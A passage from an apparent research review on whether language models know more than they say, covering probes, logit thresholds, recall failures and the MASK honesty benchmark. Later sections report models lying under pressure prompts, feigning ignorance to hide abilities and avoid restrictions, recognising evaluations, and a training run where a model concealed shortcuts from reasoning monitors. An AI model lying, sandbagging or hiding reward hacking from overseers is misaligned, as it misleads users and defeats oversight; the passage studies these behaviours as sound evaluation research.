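Forced-answer tests separate the two cases. Requiring a reply produces the right answer if the model was withholding it because its threshold was high, and a wrong answer if the model can't recall the right one. If Gemma had abstained on the Volvo question, the forced-free comparison would have correctly counted the abstention as well placed, because Gemma would otherwise have answered "BMW". A developer who took the probe's result as a sign of excessive caution and trained the model to answer more freely would get more wrong answers.

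Gekhman and colleagues' experiment doesn't perfectly separate what a model knows from what it is willing to assert. The prompt for Llama and Mistral instructed them to output "None" if they couldn't answer, though it also instructed them to try their best. "None" would count as a wrong candidate, so abstentions could account for some of the gap in those two models. Abstentions can't easily explain the result for Gemma, which had the largest gap and whose prompt didn't offer that option.

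The distinction also affects what counts as honesty. In their survey, Li and colleagues class a model as dishonest when it fails to give an answer it "knows" internally. That definition includes models that can't retrieve the answer as well as those that suppress it.

Recall failures also show up in behaviour. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages in their test. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Without writing out its reasoning, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones, a difference of 22 points. The larger difference in recall suggests that the model had stored most of the rare facts it failed to produce.

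Sok and colleagues tested whether models recognise the correct start of an answer even when they are unlikely to produce it. They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and paired questions that had the same type of answer. They then started the answer to each question with either its own correct first token or its partner's. For example, the answer to a question about an Olympic host city might start with "P" for Paris or "L" for London. They compared cases where the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

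However, the models seldom found the right beginning by themselves. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually continued its own wrong beginning more confidently than the correct one.

### Comparing internal signals with the training data

Neither a wrong answer nor a probe shows whether a fact was in the model's training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They counted how often people, places and other entities appeared in the data, and wrote four-option questions about entities that appeared often and entities that appeared exactly once. They also trained probes to predict from the models' activations whether an answer was correct.

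| Model size | Accuracy, frequent | Accuracy, seen once | Probe score, frequent | Probe score, seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87% | 54% | 82% | 84% |
| 13B | 88% | 61% | 83% | 82% |
| 32B | 92% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the smallest model stores rare facts it fails to express, and that this gap narrows as models grow. The 84% and 54% measure different things, and Ye and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. A probe could separate right from wrong answers 84% of the time by recognising the model's errors, without containing the correct answers to the questions the model got wrong.

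To avoid this problem, Ye and colleagues compare ranks. Among 24 combinations of model, prompt and entity frequency, the 7B model's result on rare entities ranks 9th by probe score and 23rd by accuracy. But accuracy and discrimination often don't rise together, as in Cacioli's four small models, so the ranks could differ even if the model had no hidden answers.

After correcting for guessing among four options, an accuracy of 54% means that the model knew about 38% of the facts about entities that appeared once in its training data. So it retained many of these facts in a form it could use. The other 62% could be facts that it saw in training but never retained, or facts that it retained but can't recall.

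Ye and colleagues also wrote questions about events after the models' training. On these, the 7B model's probe score fell from 80–83% to 61–64%, and the 32B model's from 71–78% to about 51%. One would expect these drops if the signal depends on training. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because they kept only questions that all three models had failed in 11 open-ended attempts each.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. On academic questions from the training data, the share of correct judgements rose from 28% for the 7B model to 84% for the 32B model. Most of this rise could reflect a change of threshold, from rejecting nearly every answer to accepting nearly every answer, rather than a gain in self-knowledge. The 7B model had answered 76% of the questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have given 24% correct judgements. The 32B model had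 answered 83% correctly, so accepting every answer would have given 83%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how the balance between accepting and rejecting changed with model size.

### What outside testers cannot do

A probe requires a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for their commercial models. Outside testers therefore can't probe GPT-5 or Gemini 3, though the developers can. If the company also withholds token probabilities, testers can't calculate P(True) directly or measure the probability the model assigns to an answer it never gives. They then can't compute either side of Gekhman and colleagues' comparison. Tracing a fact to the training data, as in LUMOS, also requires access to that data.

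Sok and colleagues' cue is less demanding, since the researcher only needs to be able to write the beginning of the model's reply. Calderon and colleagues' method uses ordinary questions and costs about $500 for a leading model. They suggest that, in the right context, a model may express some knowledge that seems visible only in its activations. If a model answers correctly after seeing the opening of a Wikipedia article but not when asked directly, that is evidence of a recall failure, obtained without a probe.

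In behavioural tests, a correct answer under some condition suggests that the model has the fact, but failure under every condition tried doesn't show that the fact is missing. Probes could in principle find knowledge that these tests miss, but Gekhman and colleagues applied theirs only to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because generating and labelling so many answers takes a lot of computation. Their 40% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much a current leading model knows but can't produce.

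## Checking whether a probe has found hidden knowledge

A high AUC shows that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones, but the probe may be relying on something simpler than knowledge that the model's answers conceal. Four questions help to rule out simpler explanations:

1. Is the signal already in the model's output probabilities?
2. Could a classifier do as well from the wording of the answer alone?
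3. Does the probe work on kinds of problem that it wasn't trained on?
4. Does the model use the information when it answers?

Another precaution is to train a second probe on altered labels as a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. In one control, all activations from the same position share a random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying the position. The real probe has detected more than position only if its AUC is higher than the control's.

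### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 600 logic problems built from 30 patterns of proof with 20 topics each. The model reads premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each problem appears once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers carried no information about which conclusions were valid.

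The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the patterns, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every pattern. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. This does not by itself show hidden knowledge, because the model's own logit margin, the difference between its scores for YES and NO, already had an AUC of 0.89.

The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81%. With this cut-off, an answer counts as YES only if the model gives YES a probability above about 95%, relative to NO.

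A better cut-off couldn't improve accuracy much. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart (d′). If the margins form two bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off would be 80.5% accurate. The probe reached 90%, so it found some information that the margin lacked.

Villuri and colleagues never fitted the cut-off on the pattern they were testing. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off, but only because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. A cut-off fitted to one wording of the prompt was less accurate on other wordings, scoring between 63% and 83%.

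Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as correcting the cut-off. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUC hardly changed (0.88 before and 0.89 after), so the rise in accuracy is not good evidence that the examples taught the model logic.

Larger models of the same family had much less of a problem:

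| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy if limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01. The probe was right on about 52 of the 4B model's 82 errors, but its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was wrong on about 30 questions the model had answered correctly.

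Output probabilities also did well in a broader comparison. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice knowledge tests. They used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers. In all 36 combinations of model and test, this probe was less accurate than the best method based on the probabilities of the option letters, by 3.4 to 26 points. But in 34 of the 36, it was more accurate than scoring each answer by the probability of its text. A probe can therefore appear to reveal hidden knowledge only because the tester compared it with the weaker output score.

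### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to find out why:

| Diagnosis | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | correcting one number |
| Information missed by the output | near 0.5 | high | reading the activations |
| Information absent | low | low | nothing that reads this model's activations |

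The last diagnosis is less certain than the table suggests, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find.

The researchers built a task to check that their method doesn't find knowledge where there is none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, and the model must say whether it ends at a stated position, such as (−3, 2). The stated position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, because every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.50.

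The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no hidden knowledge to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The results on short paths don't fit that conclusion well. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off on the margin would be only about 56% accurate, compared with 65% for the probe. This is a weak signal in a very small model, but most of it failed to reach the output, and this task had the best protection against surface cues.

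The three diagnoses also leave out a case that the researchers encountered. When they replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. Reversing the letters would fix this, but moving the threshold can't.

### What the wording gives away

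The probe's AUC of 0.96 on the logic problems partly reflects how plausible the conclusions sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82, even though it's impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows without them. In 527 of the 600 main pairs, the invalid conclusion differed from the valid one by a negation, and negated conclusions often sound odd. The better evidence comes from 46 invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped. On those, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

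Wording is a bigger problem when models write their own conclusions. The researchers compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format. When two stronger language models graded the 4B model's conclusions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.95 and the probe had 0.82. The models' failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could recognise them without evaluating the logic.

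Keyword grading had hidden this difference. With keyword grades, the probe scored 0.86 and the ten features 0.87, because an answer's length and style affect how many keywords it contains. The graders accepted 5.5% of answers, while keyword grading accepted 15.7%.

This result doesn't apply to all written answers. For example, "Blur" and "Oasis" are both complete one-word replies, so length and format can't show which one is right.

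Surface cues don't explain every successful probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text.

The advantage of using activations over the text may depend on what the probe is meant to predict. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best features of the prompt, but improved predictions of whether a model would decline or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper attributes this difference to declining being the model's own decision, which the activations must encode, while correctness depends on facts outside the model. If this holds more widely, probes will measure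 willingness to answer better than they measure knowledge.

### New kinds of problem

Probes often fail when the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes restricted to a few features relied on almost entirely different features for different tasks. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on a similar question-answering task. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found in Llama-3.3-70B that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others. The same probes did poorly on flattering lies and on statements made after an instruction to act as a dishonest person, which makes true statements the unexpected ones.

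Even a probe that does transfer may be tracking whether the model judges its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics and film, then judged in a separate prompt whether its answers were correct. The useful comparison is between right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. A probe that tracks correctness should score the right answers higher, while the order should reverse if it tracks the model's judgement.

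The usual kind of probe often scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred from mathematics to films and back in every model, while the correctness direction ranked the answers worse than chance. A tester learns little from a probe that reads self-judgement that they couldn't learn by asking the model. The study included only confident judgements and questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, so it doesn't show how often self-judgement and correctness conflict.

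### Does the model use the information?

A probe can find information that has no influence on the answer. To check whether it has any, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs questions that ask whether one thing causes another with questions that ask the reverse. One test edits the activations to remove the direction that separates the two kinds of question. Another replaces a single number, the position along that direction, with its value from the paired question. If the information drives the answer, the answer should change from YES to NO.

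The features with the most weight in a probe may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into separate features of the activations and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off features chosen only by their weight in the probe.

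Villuri and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their probe passes the third check but not the fourth. Correcting the margin's cut-off doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe found, because it changes how the tester reads the output without changing the model's computation.

### How well *Inside-Out* holds up

A wrong threshold can't by itself explain the main result of *Inside-Out*, that a probe ranked candidate answers to factual questions better than any score based on the model's output. The measure K depends only on how a score orders the answers to the same question. In the Volvo example, P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" 0.980, "BMW" 0.941 and "Volvo" 0.926. Subtracting 3 from each logit margin would lower these scores to about 0.71, 0.44 and 0.38, but the order, and therefore K, would stay the same.

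Gekhman and colleagues had already made the comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend. They calculated P(True) from the logits of two letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so ranking answers by P(True) gives the same order as ranking them by the logit margin. The probe still ranked the answers better than P(True) did.

But a bias that varies between answers could change the ranking. If a model tends to accept famous names, for instance, "BMW" will move up relative to "Volvo Buses". Another prompt might reduce such a bias, but the researchers report only one for P(True). They also didn't show the model two candidates side by side and ask which was right. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that comparing options can work much better than scoring answers one at a time.

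K counts ties as failures, which puts P(True) at a disadvantage. If the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" received half credit, P(True) would have a K of 5.5/8 instead of 5/8, and the probe's lead on this question would shrink from 60% to 45%.

Rounding may have given many of a question's candidates the same P(True) score. The scores 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926 match 251/256, 241/256 and 237/256, and bfloat16, a number format widely used to run language models, can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. Three scores are weak evidence that P(True) was rounded this way, but a tester can avoid the problem by calculating the logit margin at higher precision and giving ties half credit.

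Surface cues are a more serious worry. All the right answers in the probe's training data matched the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones were randomly sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe could therefore have partly learned to recognise tidy, standard names, which would make it favour the reference answers that the researchers added to the test questions by hand.

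This matters most for the claim that models perfectly know some answers that they never produce in 1,000 attempts, because the top-ranked answer in those cases is always one that the researchers added. But many of the wrong candidates are tidy names too, so style alone would rarely put the right one first. The probe also picked the correct answer slightly more often than answer probability did (23.7% compared with 22.3%) when the only candidates were answers that the models had produced themselves.

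The maze task suggests a direct test. For each question, the researchers could add the reference answers from other questions of the same type as options. A question about a manufacturer would then include other manufacturers' names in the same style. If the probe still ranked the right one first, style couldn't be the reason.

Even when a probe compares answers to the same question, it can rely on cues other than correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on early activations scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. But in 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the correct answer reached its conclusion later than the incorrect one, so the probe may have partly detected how far along the reasoning was.

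Grading errors could distort K, but they can't explain the whole gap. The grader was more than 99% accurate overall, mainly because wrong answers far outnumbered right ones, but about 9% of the manufacturer answers it accepted were wrong. For record labels, the human check found no errors, and the probe still beat every output score in all three models.

The experiment doesn't settle the third and fourth checks. The probe was trained and tested on different facts but the same four types of question, so we can't tell whether it would work on other types, such as questions about birthplaces. The researchers also didn't change any activations to see whether the models use the information the probe reads. The evidence for a gap in ranking is therefore fairly good, but the estimate of its average size, 40%, may be too high.

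### Answers in the wrong order

Some models rank the wrong answers above the right ones, and the choice of threshold cannot explain this. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock studied six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, then calculated d′ from the AUC of these scores. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

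The post-trained version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which means that, given one human text and one AI text, it would rate the human text as more AI-like about 76% of the time. A bias towards answering "human" would not explain this, because it would lower every text's score equally and leave their order unchanged.

Probes separated the same texts well, with a median d′ of 2.66 on newspaper articles and 1.35 on chat messages. They fail the second check as evidence of anything deeper than word frequencies, because a classifier based on those frequencies did better on the chat messages (1.73). They also fail the third check, because probes trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model that applies the same cues to every kind of text may therefore be right about one kind and systematically wrong about another.

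Post-training lowered d′ for authorship by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56, and lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons. In a second task, with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", it mostly improved the answers:

| Judgment | Model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Authorship, newspaper articles | Qwen3 8B | −0.36 | −1.01 |
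| Authorship, chat messages | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest this test of negated statements can measure, in all six base models, including the two that answered badly, Apertus and OLMo 2. Those two base models may have ignored the word "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements and applied it to negated ones, it classified true statements as false and false ones as true, as it would if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together.

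Swapping activations between versions of a model provides evidence about whether the model uses the information a probe finds. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before post-training and −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. Laubrock ran the later version but replaced its activations halfway through the network with those of the base model. Replacing them at the question that follows the text restored d′ to 0.41, but replacing them at the text itself did not (−0.11). By this depth, the difference between the versions lay in how they processed the question after reading the text. In the lower layers, the activations at the text also contributed to the difference.

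Training data can determine whether a model's answers tend to be right or wrong. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training of the OLMo 2 base model. Compared with the same training without these examples, d′ rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on newspaper articles but fell from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages. The model apparently learned to rely on cues that work for news but mislead on chats.

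Raising the prompt's stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% mainly moved the threshold, but in 28 of 72 comparisons it also changed d′ by more than chance would explain. Researchers measuring how training affects d′ therefore need to keep the prompt identical, as Laubrock did.

Both studies used small open models and asked them to judge text that was already in the prompt. Recalling a fact is a different task, because a question about who played at the Boardwalk, for example, contains no candidate answer for the model to accept or reject.

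## Judging whether a capable model is honest about what it knows

A model that has the right answer somewhere in its activations and doesn't give it may be failing to retrieve it, or it may be dishonest. Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it takes to be true, while accuracy is agreement with the world. For the question of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the two can combine in four ways:

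| | Names Oasis (true) | Names Blur (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | takes Oasis to be the answer | takes Blur to be the answer |
| **Dishonest** | takes Blur to be the answer | takes Oasis to be the answer |

A test that only compares a model's answers with the facts does not measure honesty. It would fail an honest model that is wrong and pass one that tries to mislead but gives the right answer by accident.

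Researchers usually use the word "belief" for what a model takes to be true, without assuming that it resembles a human belief. To measure honesty, a tester has to establish what the model believes separately from what it asserts.

### How MASK works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model can seem more honest merely because it knows more. Their own test has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a statement that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

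The model first receives a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to give it a reason to assert something false. Some of these prompts ask the model to write disinformation, invent statistics, or continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. Others put the model in a role where the truth is inconvenient, or invite it to stand by an earlier lie.

The tester then asks about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the statement is either true or false, two more questions ask about related details. A language model works out what position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions:

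| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Category | Counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | agrees with them | honest | no |
| consistent | contradicts them | lie | yes |
| consistent | takes no clear position | evasive | no |
| inconsistent, or "I don't know" | anything | no belief | no |

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. (In one group of examples the prompt itself supplies the facts, so there are no neutral questions.)

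The extra questions reduce the risk of mistaking guesses for beliefs. A model that guesses "true" or "false" at random gives three matching answers 25% of the time and five matching answers 6% of the time. But requiring every answer to match also excludes uncertain knowledge. If a model answers a true/false question correctly 80% of the time, even three attempts will all agree only about half the time.

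### What the scores show

These are the results for five models. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of honest answers and lies:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
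| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best MASK honesty score of the models tested, though its neutral answers were accurate on only 23% of the examples. It rarely lied, mainly because it rarely had both a stable belief and a clear answer to compare with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same score, but Claude told the truth under pressure more than twice as often. Comparisons of models on MASK should therefore include the shares of honest and evasive answers as well as the score.

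This also affects the study's best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Small models have fewer beliefs to contradict, which inflates their honesty scores. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared under a stricter measure that ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted even one lie as a failure. So there is good evidence that scale doesn't make models more honest, but only weak evidence that it makes them less honest.

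The rates of lying also don't describe ordinary use. When assembling the examples, Ren and colleagues dropped or rewrote prompts that didn't draw a dishonest response, so the test concentrates on situations where models tend to lie. The automated grading adds some uncertainty too, since it agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an assertion. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated detector on MASK's unfinished drafts and found 13 apparent false alarms. In 11 of them, the model had continued a user's draft containing a false claim, for example that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. The detector classified this as asserting the claim, while the reference grader classified it as making no commitment.

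### Newer results

Meta ran the public part of MASK on more recent models for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026):

| Model | Honesty score | Without the no-belief cases |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Code World Model, final answer only | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| Code World Model, reasoning and answer | 62.7% | 55.5% |

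Code World Model scored higher when the grader could see its written reasoning, because it often stated the truth there before giving a false answer. Whether that makes it more honest depends on whether the user sees the reasoning. gpt-oss-120b did far better than the other models, but Meta counted honest answers together with answers that took no position, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed to the lead.

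*Lies We Can See* (2026), which ran the public test on 12 models that process images as well as text, also found high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Greater knowledge therefore does not inevitably lead to low honesty under pressure.

Activation steering can raise the scores without retraining. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8% to 38.0%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%.

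The two studies appear to use different scales, so the larger model's much higher starting score may not mean it was more honest. In Ren and colleagues' results, the 8B model was honest in 18.8% of cases and lied in 23.5%, while the 70B model was honest in 24.7% and lied in 44.9%. The 8B model's starting score is close to its share of honest answers, but the 70B model's is close to the share of cases in which it didn't lie. On the second scale, the 8B model would have started at about 76%. A model can raise its score on that scale by becoming evasive, so an improvement may not mean it gives more honest answers.

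### When the neutral answers are not neutral

MASK treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, but training shapes those answers too. If a developer has trained a model to deny a well-documented event, the model will deny it in every neutral answer and under pressure, so MASK will classify the model as honest but inaccurate. Repeating the question shows that an answer is stable but doesn't show that it is sincere.

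*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting lies, accepts evidence from outside the conversation about what a model believes. Under one of its criteria, a model believes a statement if it predicts its training text well and could not have done so without absorbing the statement. This criterion helps when the tester has the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact when asked, as Calderon and colleagues' results on stored facts show.

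Another approach is to set tasks that depend on the denied event without mentioning it. Ren and colleagues note that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also use this belief when giving directions to the capital. If the model relies on the event in these tasks but denies it when asked, its default answer probably doesn't reflect what it believes. If it acts in every task as if the event hadn't happened, there is less reason to call it dishonest, because its behaviour is consistent with what it asserts.

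The pressure prompt may also change what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may be honestly reporting a belief that the new context changed. The paper also questions whether a model is trying to deceive anyone when it follows an instruction to play a deceptive character, and one of its examples comes from MASK. Ren and colleagues reduced both problems by leaving obvious fiction and prompts that claim new evidence out of MASK, but they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply.

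MASK asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its replies had been true. Its answers matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had either lied or told the truth. This supports MASK's category of lies, but the check excluded evasive replies, so it provides no evidence about models that pretend not to know.

### Feigned ignorance

If a model knows that the answer to a question is "Oasis" but replies "I don't know", it has made a false statement about itself. Most tests don't detect this because they check only statements about the world.

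Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but gives only 30 of them, falsely claims not to know the other 30, and honestly abstains on the remaining 40. Another knows only 30 answers, gives them all, and abstains on the rest. Both have 30 right answers, no wrong ones and 70 abstentions, so both have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of 30. If the first model had instead given false answers to the 30 questions it claimed not to know, its hallucination rate would have been 43% and its net score zero. A model therefore scores better on these metrics if it hides its knowledge by claiming ignorance than if it hides it by giving false answers.

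MASK doesn't penalise a model for pretending not to know something. It classes a model that answers the neutral questions but claims ignorance under pressure as evasive, and one that claims ignorance throughout as having no belief. Neither counts as lying, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would get an honesty score of 100%. Excluding the cases without a belief doesn't help if the model pretends only under pressure, because evasions still count in its favour. The scoring works this way because Ren and colleagues chose to measure explicit falsehoods, not the withholding of information.

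Feigned ignorance is easy to spot when the subject is famous. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists it as a type of refusal and gives the example of a model that says it is "drawing a blank" when asked to explain evolution. A grader would know the ignorance was feigned because a language model's training text would have covered evolution. When the fact is obscure, such as where a band played its first gig, a grader can't tell a false claim of ignorance from a true one.

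Some newer tests count certain kinds of withholding as deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies, covers strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. DeceptionBench counts evasive replies as deceptive if they serve a hidden goal. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* couldn't identify such replies without being given the goal. Providing it raised the detector's overall AUC on DeceptionBench from 0.926 to 0.976. But evaluators seldom know whether a model has a goal for staying silent, or what that goal is.

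### Caution is not deceit

Most false claims of ignorance are probably not attempts to deceive. Suppose a model is 60% sure the answer is "Oasis" but answers only when it is at least 75% sure. When it says "I don't know", the user learns that the model can't vouch for an answer, which is roughly what the user needs to know. A model that replies "I'd rather not answer" is also honest, because it is open about withholding the answer.

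Even if a model withholds much of what it knows, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Park and colleagues' experiment, that doesn't prove it is being deceitful. It may be poor at judging what it knows, which might also explain why models give false reasons for abstaining.

Showing that a model feigned ignorance requires evidence that it was confident enough in the answer to give it in other circumstances, and that it abstained because of the effect on the listener. Smith and colleagues distinguish this kind of deception from a conditioned response. They describe a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, a model trained to reply "I don't know" whenever a certain topic comes up may just be reacting to the topic.

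An evaluator can test whether a model abstains out of caution or to hide what it knows by changing the consequence of a right answer while keeping the penalty for a wrong one the same. For instance, one version of a prompt could say that a high score will lead the developer to restrict the model, and another could say that it will change nothing. A model that hides its abilities to avoid restrictions has a reason to abstain more in the first version, but a cautious model doesn't. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model abstains, so the evaluator would need to test many paraphrases of both versions before attributing a difference to the consequence.

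### What greater capability changes

More capable models have more knowledge to withhold and are better at recognising when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

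A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises the company for giving little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. In an honesty test, a model could recognise a pressure prompt and tell the truth because it thinks it is being tested. Comparing scores on MASK's public and private examples would help show whether a model had memorised the test, but not whether it recognised that kind of prompt.

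Training can also change what a model discloses more than what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

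That experiment was about reasoning on tasks, not factual questions, but it is a reason to be careful when a developer reports that training has made a model more candid. If the training rewarded replies that sounded candid, the evaluator needs a measure of honesty that the reward did not depend on.

### A diagnostic table

The next table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation for a missing or wrong answer. "Changed stakes" means a change in the penalty for a wrong answer or in any other consequence of answering. The probe column assumes that the probe has passed the checks for surface cues and for transfer to new problems.

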